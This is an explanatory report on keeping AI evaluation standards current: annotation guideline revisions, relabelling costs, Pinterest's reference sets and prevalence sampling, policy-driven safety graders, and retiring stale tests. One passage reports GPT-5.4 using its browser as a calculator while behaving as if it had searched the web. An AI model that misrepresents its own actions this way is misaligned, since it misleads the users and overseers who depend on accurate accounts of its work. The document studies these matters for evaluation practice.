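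The team also had to change the task. Annotators were originally supposed to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and looking at the surroundings. This made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

Annotators are now going through the images a second time with the final guidelines to catch remaining errors and add tags that didn't exist when they labelled the earlier images. They also see suggestions from stronger AI models than in the first pass. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor corrections, so their experience is less hopeless than their title implies.

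The revisions were worth making, because the relabelling found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images needed more than one label. However, the study followed only one team, and a larger pilot might have revealed the problem with tiny objects before the main work began. The bank's refund rules are also much narrower than 1,000 categories of object, so the bank can probably settle more of them in advance. But a team can eventually finish labelling ImageNet's fixed set of images, while the bank's assistant produces new replies every day.

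### Whether frequent revision is itself a fault

One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that guidelines changed too quickly for raters to enforce them consistently. If only half the team has read the latest update, raters may disagree more than they would have under the old, imperfect rule.

For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from companies and research institutes who work on labelled data for self-driving cars. The specialists reported that teams often changed the rules in reaction to a problem without updating the documentation or retraining annotators. This led to misread instructions, inconsistent labels and batches that had to be corrected. One specialist also pointed out that guidelines can't be both concise and complete, so each added exception makes them harder to use.

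These complaints are partly about how companies revise their rules, and better documentation and training would help. But even a well-explained change takes time to learn. If the bank's reviewers needed two weeks to get used to each new version, they would spend nearly half their time adjusting with monthly revisions, compared with about 15% with quarterly ones.

Refusing to revise doesn't keep judgements stable either. The written standard stays the same, but reviewers fill its gaps in different ways.

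The bank should therefore collect ordinary changes and introduce them together every three months, with examples and a short test, which also limits the cost of revision. Until then, reviewers can label cases the rules don't cover as "other". If a gap in the rules could endanger a customer, such as having no rule for the remark "life is no longer worth living", the bank should issue a correction that day and confirm that every reviewer has read it.

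When a new version takes effect, reviewers should label the same sample under both the old and the new rules. If 6% of replies fail under the old version and 4% under the new one, the bank can mark the break on its chart and show both figures for that month. A manager can then see that the two-point drop came from the change in rules and not from the assistant.

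## What it costs to renew a judgement standard

A company can reword a rule in an afternoon, but its reference set, reviewers, stored labels and model graders will still follow the old version. Suppose the bank decides that goodwill credits count as refunds. Before it can compare new failure rates with old ones, it has to do five jobs:

| Job | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule | Defines a goodwill credit, adds borderline examples and approves the text |
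| Relabel the reference set | Has experts decide the correct label for each stored item under the new rule |
| Retrain reviewers | Explains the change and gives reviewers practice cases |
| Backfill old labels | Has reviewers relabel stored replies that the change affects |
| Retest model graders | Gives graders the new rule and compares their labels with the experts' |

### An invented rule change

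The bank's team is small, so this example uses an invented company with 300 reviewers, 2,000 items in its reference set and 50,000 stored labels. The company changes one rule, which affects a tenth of the stored labels. It pays experts $90 an hour and reviewers $22, both within the range of pay for such work in 2025 and 2026.

| Job | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the reference set | 2,000 items × 2 experts × 6 minutes, at $90 an hour | $36,000 |
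| Retrain reviewers | 300 reviewers × 3 hours, at $22 an hour | $19,800 |
| Backfill old labels | 5,000 labels × 3 minutes, at $22 an hour | $5,500 |
| Total | | $61,300 |

The reference set accounts for 59% of the total. Each expert needs 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to go through it. The company could start testing sooner if the experts began with the few hundred items most likely to change.

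The backfill is cheap only because the company can tell which tenth of its 50,000 outputs this change affects. If its labels were too coarse for that, reviewers would have to reread every output. The backfill would then cost $55,000, which is $49,500 more, and the total would rise to $110,800.

When a rule becomes more lenient, the affected outputs are among the recorded failures, so reviewers can find them by failure category. When a rule becomes stricter, the affected outputs are among the passes, which usually have no category. The bank's reviewers passed replies that offered goodwill credits, so a search for the category "invented a refund rule" wouldn't find them. The bank could search the text for "credit" or "goodwill", but would miss a reply that offered "a little something for the trouble". Recording the subject of every reply would make such replies easier to find.

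### What the sum leaves out

The $61,300 doesn't include rewriting the rule, retesting the graders or resolving disagreements between the two experts. If the experts differ on 10% of the reference items and a third expert spends ten minutes on each disputed item, the extra review adds $3,000.

Training takes reviewers away from labelling. At three minutes a label, they could have produced 18,000 labels in the 900 hours they spent training. The company may also have to pay agency fees, translate the new rule, and correct mistakes that reviewers make while getting used to it.

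Six minutes per item would be too little for many records of what an AI agent did. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that, at $20 an hour, labelling such records costs $9.20 each for one benchmark, on which three experts worked through three rounds, and $38 each for another. These figures imply about 28 minutes and almost two hours of work per record, compared with 12 minutes in the invented example. At $90 an hour, relabelling 2,000 records would cost about $83,000 in the first case and $342,000 in the second.

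Combining several changes in one revision saves money. Twelve monthly changes like the one above would cost $735,600 a year. Introducing them in four groups of three would cost $447,600, even if training and backfilling took three times as long per revision. The company would save money because the experts would go through the reference set four times instead of twelve, provided they could check three changes in the same six minutes.

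Software can also take over some of the training by correcting reviewers as they work. *RE-AD* (2026) describes a tool that flags possible breaches of the labelling rules before an annotator submits a label, leaving the annotator to fix or dismiss each one. During a month of commercial use, annotators accepted 82% of the flags and fixed the labels, and dismissed the rest as false alarms. The 82% doesn't show how many errors the tool missed, and some annotators may have accepted flags without checking them.

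### Pinterest's reference set

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has a system for keeping a judgement standard current. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests the people and models that apply its content rules to users' posts.

Pinterest ranks its sources of labels in what it calls a "Pyramid of Truth". Policy experts, who write the rules and have the final say on what they mean, are at the top. Below them, highly trained specialists label the reference set. Leads, who are experienced reviewers, oversee the bottom level, where human teams, language models and simpler software produce most of the labels. Labels from the top are more trustworthy, but they are scarcer and cost more.

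Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. When specialists add items to the reference set, Pinterest publishes a new version of the set and leaves the old one unchanged, so it can repeat an earlier test exactly. Each new version of the set also triggers tests of the current reviewers and models.

Pinterest looks for new items that differ from those already in its reference set. Candidates come from user reports and from the samples it uses to measure how common violations are. A small model uses an image's visual content to estimate how likely the image is to belong to the set, an estimate called a propensity score. Pinterest prioritizes images with low scores so that specialists spend their time on unfamiliar material.

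Pinterest measures how well the reference set represents its platform in two ways. Its software sorts images into 256 broad visual groups, and the first measure is the share of those groups that appear in the set. The second compares the mix of groups in the set with the mix on the live site, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Pinterest expects some difference because it deliberately includes extra rare and borderline content in the set.

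An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily difficult, however. Two similar beach photographs may fall on opposite sides of a rule about nudity, and a search for new-looking images would skip the second. The bank would have the same problem with two refund replies that differ by one word, so it should also add cases its reviewers disagreed on.

When a policy changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the existing reference set under the new version and keep both sets of labels. Before anyone retrains a reviewer or adjusts a model, they can count how many items moved from acceptable to violating and how many moved the other way. In the invented example, suppose 180 of the 2,000 items change from acceptable to violating and 20 change from violating to acceptable. If the policy's author only meant to make the rule stricter, those 20 changes may come from a mistake in the wording.

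Pinterest then tests every reviewer and model against the new labels alone. Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect a labeller who has become worse at applying the unchanged rules, because the overall score will fall. But the overall score may not reveal a labeller who ignores the change. If a labeller was right on 95% of items under the old rule and keeps applying it after 10% of the labels have changed, they will still be right on about 86% of items overall, but on only 5% of the changed ones. Pinterest should therefore report a separate score for the changed items.

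### Pinterest's comparison of people and models

Tian and colleagues used a reference set of adult content to compare one non-expert reviewer, the majority vote of three, and five AI models. They tried most models with "balanced" instructions and some with instructions designed to minimise false alarms. They publish only the differences from the single reviewer, in percentage points:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Violations caught | Acceptable items wrongly flagged | Caught minus wrongly flagged |
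|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three people | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, fewest false alarms | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | −4.1 | +6.6 | +18.9 | −12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fewest false alarms | −7.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 | −24.1 |
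| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | −10.9 | +22.6 | +57.2 | −34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fewest false alarms | −6.7 | +17.3 | +39.9 | −22.6 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models were about as good as one non-expert but not as good as the specialists. That is fair for GPT-5 with balanced instructions, but it overstates the performance of the Gemini models, which flagged far more acceptable items. In the table's last column, every model did worse than one person. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the table is more useful as an example of how to compare labellers than as a guide to choosing one.

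The table also shows that human reviewers missed many violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 22.6 percentage points more of them than the single reviewer did. Since no one can catch more than 100%, that reviewer must have missed at least 22.6%. By the same reasoning, the majority vote of three reviewers missed at least 18.6%. A company that used the majority vote as its reference would have counted many of the models' correct verdicts as false alarms.

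About half the items in this reference set were violations. On a real platform violations are rare, so false alarms matter more. If the single reviewer wrongly flags 5% of acceptable items, GPT-5 with balanced instructions would wrongly flag 21.5%. In 10,000 items with 100 violations, the reviewer would raise 495 false alarms and GPT-5 about 2,130. Pinterest's live systems combine several methods, so their error rates probably differ from those in the table.

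### The 30-fold saving

Pinterest used to estimate how common violations are by taking the majority vote of three people. When it switched to a language model, costs fell more than 30-fold and labelling was ten times as fast.

The saving applies to labels a company buys in bulk. Since Pinterest had been paying three people per item, the model probably costs about a tenth as much as one person. In the invented example, using a model would cut the backfill cost from $5,500 to about $550, but the total would fall only from $61,300 to $56,350. With coarse labels, the backfill cost would fall from $55,000 to $5,500.

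Pinterest keeps checking the model in two ways. First, it tests the model on the items added in each new version of the reference set. A fall in accuracy may mean that the model can't handle new kinds of content, so staff investigate and may revise its instructions. Second, it regularly repeats an old test with the same model, instructions and reference items. A change in that score can't be due to the content, so staff look for a software fault, a changed component or random variation in the model's answers.

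Pinterest chooses new items because they differ from the old ones, so they may be harder to label. The first check could therefore raise an alarm when nothing on the platform has changed. Having a few human reviewers label the same items would help, because a drop in everyone's accuracy would suggest that the items are harder.

Engineers also use the reference set to improve a model's instructions, and can stop when the model meets a target such as beating a non-expert by a fixed margin. If they try dozens of versions on the same items, they may find one that works well on those items but on few others. The company should therefore hold back part of the set for a final test.

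These checks take experts' time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a system in which experts review every change to the policy or the model's instructions, and the new version must also reach a minimum score on the reference set. This slows changes down, but prevents a reworded instruction from shifting the reported violation rate without anyone noticing.

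### Giving a model the policy as text

For years, developers enforced rules by training a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, on thousands of labelled examples. The classifier had no access to the rule itself and learned only what the examples had in common, so when the rule changed, people had to label new examples and developers had to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed putting the written policy in GPT-4's instructions. Policy experts would label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 would label the same examples without being given the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts would ask GPT-4 to explain its label, look for ambiguous wording and clarify the policy, repeating the process until they were satisfied with the results. OpenAI wrote that this shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to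 hours.

Semafor reported that, at the time, OpenAI found the method did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

OpenAI later built an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that applies written policies to its products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a version that OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download and run. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

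The larger version got only 46.3% of cases right in OpenAI's own test, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The test was strict, because each case involved several policies and counted as correct only if the model matched the experts on all of them. If each case involved ten policies, for example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would score about 46%.

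OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning through a policy also takes computing power. In some launches, Safety Reasoner and similar checks used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI limits this use by running small, fast classifiers first to select the content that needs closer examination.

Cheaper models followed in 2026. In May, Zentropi released CoPE-B, which accepts long policies and returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning, according to ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August, can run on a single consumer graphics card. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a developer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply promotes violence, and edits the question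 to change the rule. Most open safety models that joined ROOST's collection or came out elsewhere in 2026 accept a custom policy.

Someone still has to write that policy well. In ROOST's tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice on wording and length. Companies can also start from published examples, such as the rules for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). These save drafting time, but no published policy covers the bank's goodwill credits.

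### Whether models follow the new text

A model given the new policy in its instructions may still apply its old safety standard, as Song and colleagues found with images. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on requests labelled by professional annotators. They first gave the models a conventional safety policy, then two altered versions. One made every mention of self-harm acceptable and every mention of sex unacceptable. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unacceptable, even a request for help with self-harm.

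On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. The models were about as accurate with no policy as with the conventional one, so a high score under a conventional policy doesn't show that a model is using the policy.

The models could follow unfamiliar rules when the rules didn't conflict with their training. Most made no mistakes under a deliberately absurd policy that banned only ball sports. But Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the content was harmful and unrelated to sport.

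One remedy, rewording the instructions, costs almost nothing. When Alloula and colleagues removed the idea of safety from the instructions and asked the models to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have.

Sometimes a grader needs new information more than a new rule. Alloula and colleagues also tested English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the models' average F1 score by 0.06. If customers start using a new word for an overdraft, the bank may only need to add it to a glossary.

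Developers can also train models to take policies more literally. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of AI agents' work, using pairs of examples in which the actions stayed the same but the policy changed. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right 89% of the time on their own test and 72% on another, DynaBench. A rival model, DynaGuard-8B, scored 64% on their test and 80% on DynaBench. Because results depend so much on the test, the bank can't choose a grader from published scores alone.

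The bank can reduce the risk by running the old and new policies side by side. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for screening what AI agents receive and send, calls this "shadow mode". The new policy evaluates a sample of real traffic without affecting users, and the old one stays in force until the new one passes its tests. Staff examine the cases on which the two differ. These won't include cases where the verdict should have changed but didn't, so the bank also needs the relabelled reference set.

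### Relabelling fewer reference items

A model can also reduce the experts' relabelling, the largest cost in the invented example. For *CoPE*, the predecessor of CoPE-B, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) needed labels for many versions of policies on subjects such as hate speech and drug sales. They wrote a policy and had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning. A labelling tool then applied both wordings to the same content, and people reviewed only the items whose two labels differed. These disagreements often revealed an ambiguity in the policy, so the team revised it and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

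Chakrabarti and colleagues say the work is still quite time-consuming, but it saved them from relabelling everything after each major change. Suppose the two wordings give different labels for 8% of the 2,000 reference items. If both experts read those 160 items and a random 200 of the others, the work costs $6,480, compared with $36,000 for reading all 2,000.

The experts need the random 200 because a model may fail to apply the new rule in both wordings. Suppose 300 labels should change but the model changes only 100 of them, as the results of Alloula and colleagues suggest it might. If the 200 labels it missed are all among the items with matching labels, the random sample should contain about 22 of them. The experts would then know that the shortcut had failed and that they had to read the whole set.

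The method also suits some rules better than others. Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies that people could apply consistently, and left out questions of truth or intention. A rule against insults in replies would probably qualify. Whether a refund promise is false depends on the account record, so the bank would have to supply that too.

### Reusing guidelines written for people

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested how well models work from guidelines written for human annotators. The test used three collections of medical abstracts in which experts had marked terms such as diseases and chemicals. A model had to find exactly the words the experts had marked and put them in the same categories.

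They compared brief instructions, the original human guidelines, and guidelines that a model had revised. The F1 scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the collections were:

| Collection and model | Brief instructions | Human guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
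| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The human guidelines made the biggest difference on NCBI Disease, which divides diseases into unusual categories that a model would be unlikely to infer. The bank can similarly expect guidelines to help more with rules a model can't infer, such as which fees the bank refunds, than with things it may already recognise, such as a rude reply.

To revise the guidelines, the model first labelled ten abstracts, and software compared its labels with the experts'. The model then examined the most common kind of disagreement, wrote a general rule with exceptions and added it to the guidelines. The process stopped when a revision no longer improved the score on those ten abstracts. Kim and colleagues measured the final results on 100 other abstracts.

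In one case, GPT-5 had overlooked conditions in lists of a patient's symptoms. A new rule required it to mark each condition in such a list, which reduced these errors from seven to one. But the revised guidelines also led it to mark "autosomal recessive disorder" in a sentence where the experts had not.

Each full revision cost less than $4 and took at most about half an hour. But the gains were small, at 0.01 to 0.03, and only Gemini's were statistically reliable on all three collections. Ten abstracts may also be too few to reveal important problems.

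The process also needs correct labels as a target. Kim and colleagues used labels that experts had made years earlier under the same guidelines. After a rule change, no such labels exist until experts produce them. If the bank used its old labels, the model would rewrite the new rule to match the old verdicts.

### The costs that remain

Suppose the invented company uses all the cheaper methods. It checks only part of its reference set, has a model do the backfill, and keeps 30 reviewers for difficult cases.

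| Job | Mostly people | Mostly models |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the reference set | $36,000 | $6,480 |
| Retrain reviewers | $19,800 | $1,980 |
| Backfill old labels | $5,500 | $550 |
| Total | $61,300 | $9,010 |

The total cost falls by 85%, but the experts' share of it rises from 59% to 72%. If the company also cut the remaining $6,480 it spends on experts, it could not tell whether its grader had followed the new rule. Models have not removed the need for expert labels even at OpenAI, which trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

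Neither column covers deciding what the rule should be. Experts can determine whether a reply offers a goodwill credit, and a model can find thousands of similar replies. But whether the assistant should be allowed to offer one depends on how much money the bank is willing to give away and how it wants to treat customers in debt, so someone responsible for both has to decide.

That decision may take only a few meetings, but reversing a bad one means paying to renew the standard again. The company can first test a draft rule by having two experts apply it to 100 varied cases. If each expert spends six minutes per case, the trial costs $1,800, about 3% of the cost of a full renewal by people. Trials pay for themselves if they prevent one reversal in every 34 changes.

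## How labelled failures accumulate and what they are worth

Renewing old labels is worth the money only if someone will use them again. The label on the bank's false refund promise can be reused in at least five ways: as a regression test, a training example, a reference item, a count in a trend, and evidence for an audit. A label that is good enough for one use may be useless for another.

### What each use needs from the label

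Before each release, the bank can run a regression test by sending the customer's message to the new version of its assistant and checking that the old fault has not come back. The test needs the account data as well as the message, and a definition of success that covers more than the original wording. If it checked only for "a refund within two days", a version that promised one within three would pass.

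Anthropic advises writing a passing answer for each test, called a reference solution, to prove that the task and the scoring work. Faulty scoring can badly distort results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the scoring rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Tests also need several runs, because a model's answers vary. An assistant that handles a case correctly 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row.

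A training example has to show what the assistant should have written. Developers can't do much with a label like "invented a refund rule" until a reviewer adds a correct reply or picks a better one. Training can still work if some labels are wrong, but a reference item has to be right, so an expert has to confirm its verdict under the current standard.

To count a labelled reply in a trend, the bank needs its category, the version of the standard and a record of how the reply entered the batch. An auditor also needs the original reply, the evidence the reviewer saw, and a record of who made the decision and what the bank did about it. If the bank later relabels the reply, it should keep the old label alongside the new one. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly applied the March rules could seem to have made a mistake.

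### Why stored failures don't give a failure rate

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that have a given failure. A company can't work it out from its stored failures, because it finds most of them by looking where failures are likely. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs and a filter flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read every flagged output and a random 2,000 of the rest:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
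|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 3,004 | 4,980 |

The four failures in the random sample imply 4 ÷ 2,000 × 990,000 = 1,980 failures that the filter missed. Overall prevalence is therefore about 0.5%, although 30% of the flagged outputs failed.

Four failures are too few for a precise estimate, however. At 95% confidence, the true number of missed failures could be anywhere from about 540 to 5,060, so prevalence could be between 0.35% and 0.81%. The filter seems to catch 60% of failures, but the real figure could be between 37% and 85%. If reviewers read 20,000 unflagged outputs and found 40 failures, the range for prevalence would narrow to between 0.44% and 0.57%. At five minutes an output and $20 an hour, the larger review would cost about $33,300 instead of $3,300.

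The number of stored failures also depends on how many outputs the company reviews. If it loosens the filter next month, flags 20,000 outputs and finds 3,800 failures, the monthly count rises by 27% even if the assistant hasn't changed.

Past failures are also a poor guide to how a new model will behave. OpenAI builds one of its safety tests from conversations in which its models had not yet given ideal replies, and its documentation for GPT-5.5 notes that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such a test with one in which the new model wrote the next reply in a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The random sample correctly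 predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. The test built from earlier failures was right in seven, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

Random samples of conversations can still give a wrong estimate of how often a model fails. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

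### Pinterest's daily estimate

A company can estimate prevalence without reading every flagged output. In the example, reviewers could read 2,000 of the flagged outputs, or one in five, and 2,000 of the others, or one in 495. If they found 600 failures in the first group and four in the second, they would count each failure in the first group as five and each in the second as 495, for an estimated total of 4,980 (600 × 5 + 4 × 495). This matches the earlier estimate but requires only a third of the reading. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 15% (604 ÷ 4,000).

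Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day for posts that break its rules. Pinterest measures the share of views that went to such posts, so a post that many people saw counts for more. A post's chance of entering the sample depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the company's safety models. With C for a post's views, p for its chance of selection, and Y equal to 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not, the estimate is:

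prevalence = sum of (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (C ÷ p)

Dividing by p, a post's chance of selection, cancels the effect of the risk score. If the score doubles a post's chance of selection, the post counts half as much when selected. Every post keeps some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for posts that can never enter the sample.

For the same number of labels, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations into Pinterest's samples as selecting by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed correct on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few posts with very small chances of selection dominated the result. The invented example has a milder form of this problem, because one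 more failure among the unflagged outputs would add 495 to the total.

A language model labels Pinterest's sample, and its errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts. The estimated prevalence will be about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Missed violations alone would lower the estimate by only a tenth.

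Pinterest can correct for both errors with the same calculation that turned the bank's reported failure rate of 6.5% into 2%. It doesn't always do so, because measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires people to check a great many acceptable posts. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. Human reviewers check a random part of the same daily sample so that the error rates reflect what users saw.

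Since false alarms push the estimate up, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It has the model label the same posts again, and experts check the violations that affect the result most. In the invented example, an expert could reread the four unflagged failures in a few minutes. If two turned out to be fine, the estimate would fall from 4,980 to 3,990. Rereading those four wouldn't reveal failures that reviewers missed among the other 1,996 outputs.

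Pinterest stores each day's sampled posts with their weights, labels and the versions of the policy, instructions and model. After a policy change, it can backfill the labels on old samples and recalculate earlier figures. When a rule becomes stricter, this works only if the company has kept the posts that passed as well as those that failed.

Changing the labelling model can also make figures from before and after the change incomparable. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude Opus 4.6, so switching from Gemini to Claude could make violations appear to fall. Pinterest therefore uses fixed model versions where possible.

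### How stored failures lose value

A regression test stops finding faults once developers have permanently fixed the failure it checks for. In reporting on GPT-5, OpenAI said its recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that such a result may be real progress. The test can still detect a relapse, but the company needs harder cases to measure improvement.

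Tests can also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

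OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI chose these problems because they were difficult, so the rate for the whole set of 500 is probably lower. But even if all the others were sound, 16% of the set would be faulty.

The bank's conversations are private, so other companies are less likely to train on them, but the bank could itself leak test data into training by using the same failures for both. It should divide the failures into training and test sets before training begins, keeping near-identical conversations in the same set.

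### Ratings of an older model

Ratings of an old model's replies become less useful when a new model writes differently. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early response to this problem. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. The chatbot's replies changed as it improved, and a reward model trained only on older replies could quickly become less accurate, so Meta collected ratings of the latest version's replies before each new round of training.

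When Meta discarded the old material and trained the third version only on replies from the second, the model became worse at writing rhymes. Meta also trained later versions on the best replies from all earlier ones, and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used all its ratings to train the reward model, but only the latest batches to train the chatbot directly on people's preferences.

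*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained reward models, each on all ratings up to a given date, and measured how often each model chose the reply people had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Latest ratings in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
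|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was much less accurate on October's batch but no worse on December's than on October's, so the ratings didn't lose value steadily with age. Each batch seems to have contained something missing from the earlier ones, perhaps because the chatbot, the conversations or the raters had changed. The December model, trained on all four batches, was slightly more accurate on September's comparisons than the September model, so the old ratings hadn't become harmful.

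*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old corrections could improve a newer model. Amazon had human translators' edits of earlier systems' translations, but its new model already translated better than many of the edited versions. Standard preference training on these edits lowered the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

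The edits were still better than the new model's translations in a few ways, mainly style. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore selected the edits that improved style or punctuation, and they changed the training method. The new method makes both the old translation and its edited version less likely, but it does this more strongly for the old one, so the model learns what the editor improved without copying either. It also discourages the model from moving away from its own translations. The share of translations that passed every check rose by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 points when professional translators judged a smaller set. The translators' judgments also showed a 3.5-point fall in accuracy, so the old edits did some harm too.

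Experiments with replies from a different model also give mixed results. In *CroCo* (2026), training on another model's replies improved scores by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own replies worked better for mathematics and coding, while other models' replies worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and that a mixture of the two did best.

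The conversations become outdated, as do the replies. When Williams and colleagues predicted failure rates using public chats from 2023 and 2024, they were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent chats. Differences between the two groups of users may explain part of that gap. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) similarly found that models got worse at predicting text as more years separated the training text from the test text.

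### A rule for keeping, relabelling and retiring

A company should decide what to do with an item separately for each use. The bank could check its stored items once a year and after every rule change:

| What the bank finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rule has changed | Relabels the item and keeps the old label with its version |
| Two experts disagree about the right outcome | Repairs the item or stops using it as a test and reference item |
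| Developers have trained on the item or a near copy | Stops using it as a test and adds a fresh case |
| Every version has passed for a year | Runs it only before major releases, unless the failure could endanger a customer |
| The assistant no longer does this kind of task | Moves it to the archive |
| The label compares two replies from an old model | Keeps it for the reward model if it still improves accuracy on new ratings |
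| The bank may no longer keep the conversation | Deletes it and keeps only the count |

Several of these conditions come from *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), which lists reasons to retire a public test. It recommends replacing only the faulty part where possible, explaining how to read past results, and keeping retired tests available for research and legal investigations. It warns that companies have little incentive to retire tests that make their products look good. The bank should therefore write its rule before it sees the next set of results, and give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on those results.

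Retiring tests changes the pass rate. If the assistant passes 190 of 200 tests and the bank's maintainers remove 50 that it always passes, the pass rate falls from 95% to 93.3%. The maintainers should report both figures for one release, as they would after a rule change.

### Lasting advantage or upkeep

Anthropic argues that a collection of tests becomes more valuable over time, because the costs come early and are easy to see, while the benefits build up with every release. A team with good tests can adopt a better model in days, rather than spending weeks checking it. This is Anthropic's account of its own and its customers' experience, not a measured comparison, and Anthropic benefits when customers adopt new models quickly. Anthropic also says that tests need constant attention and a clear owner, which supports the opposing view that the collection is mostly upkeep.

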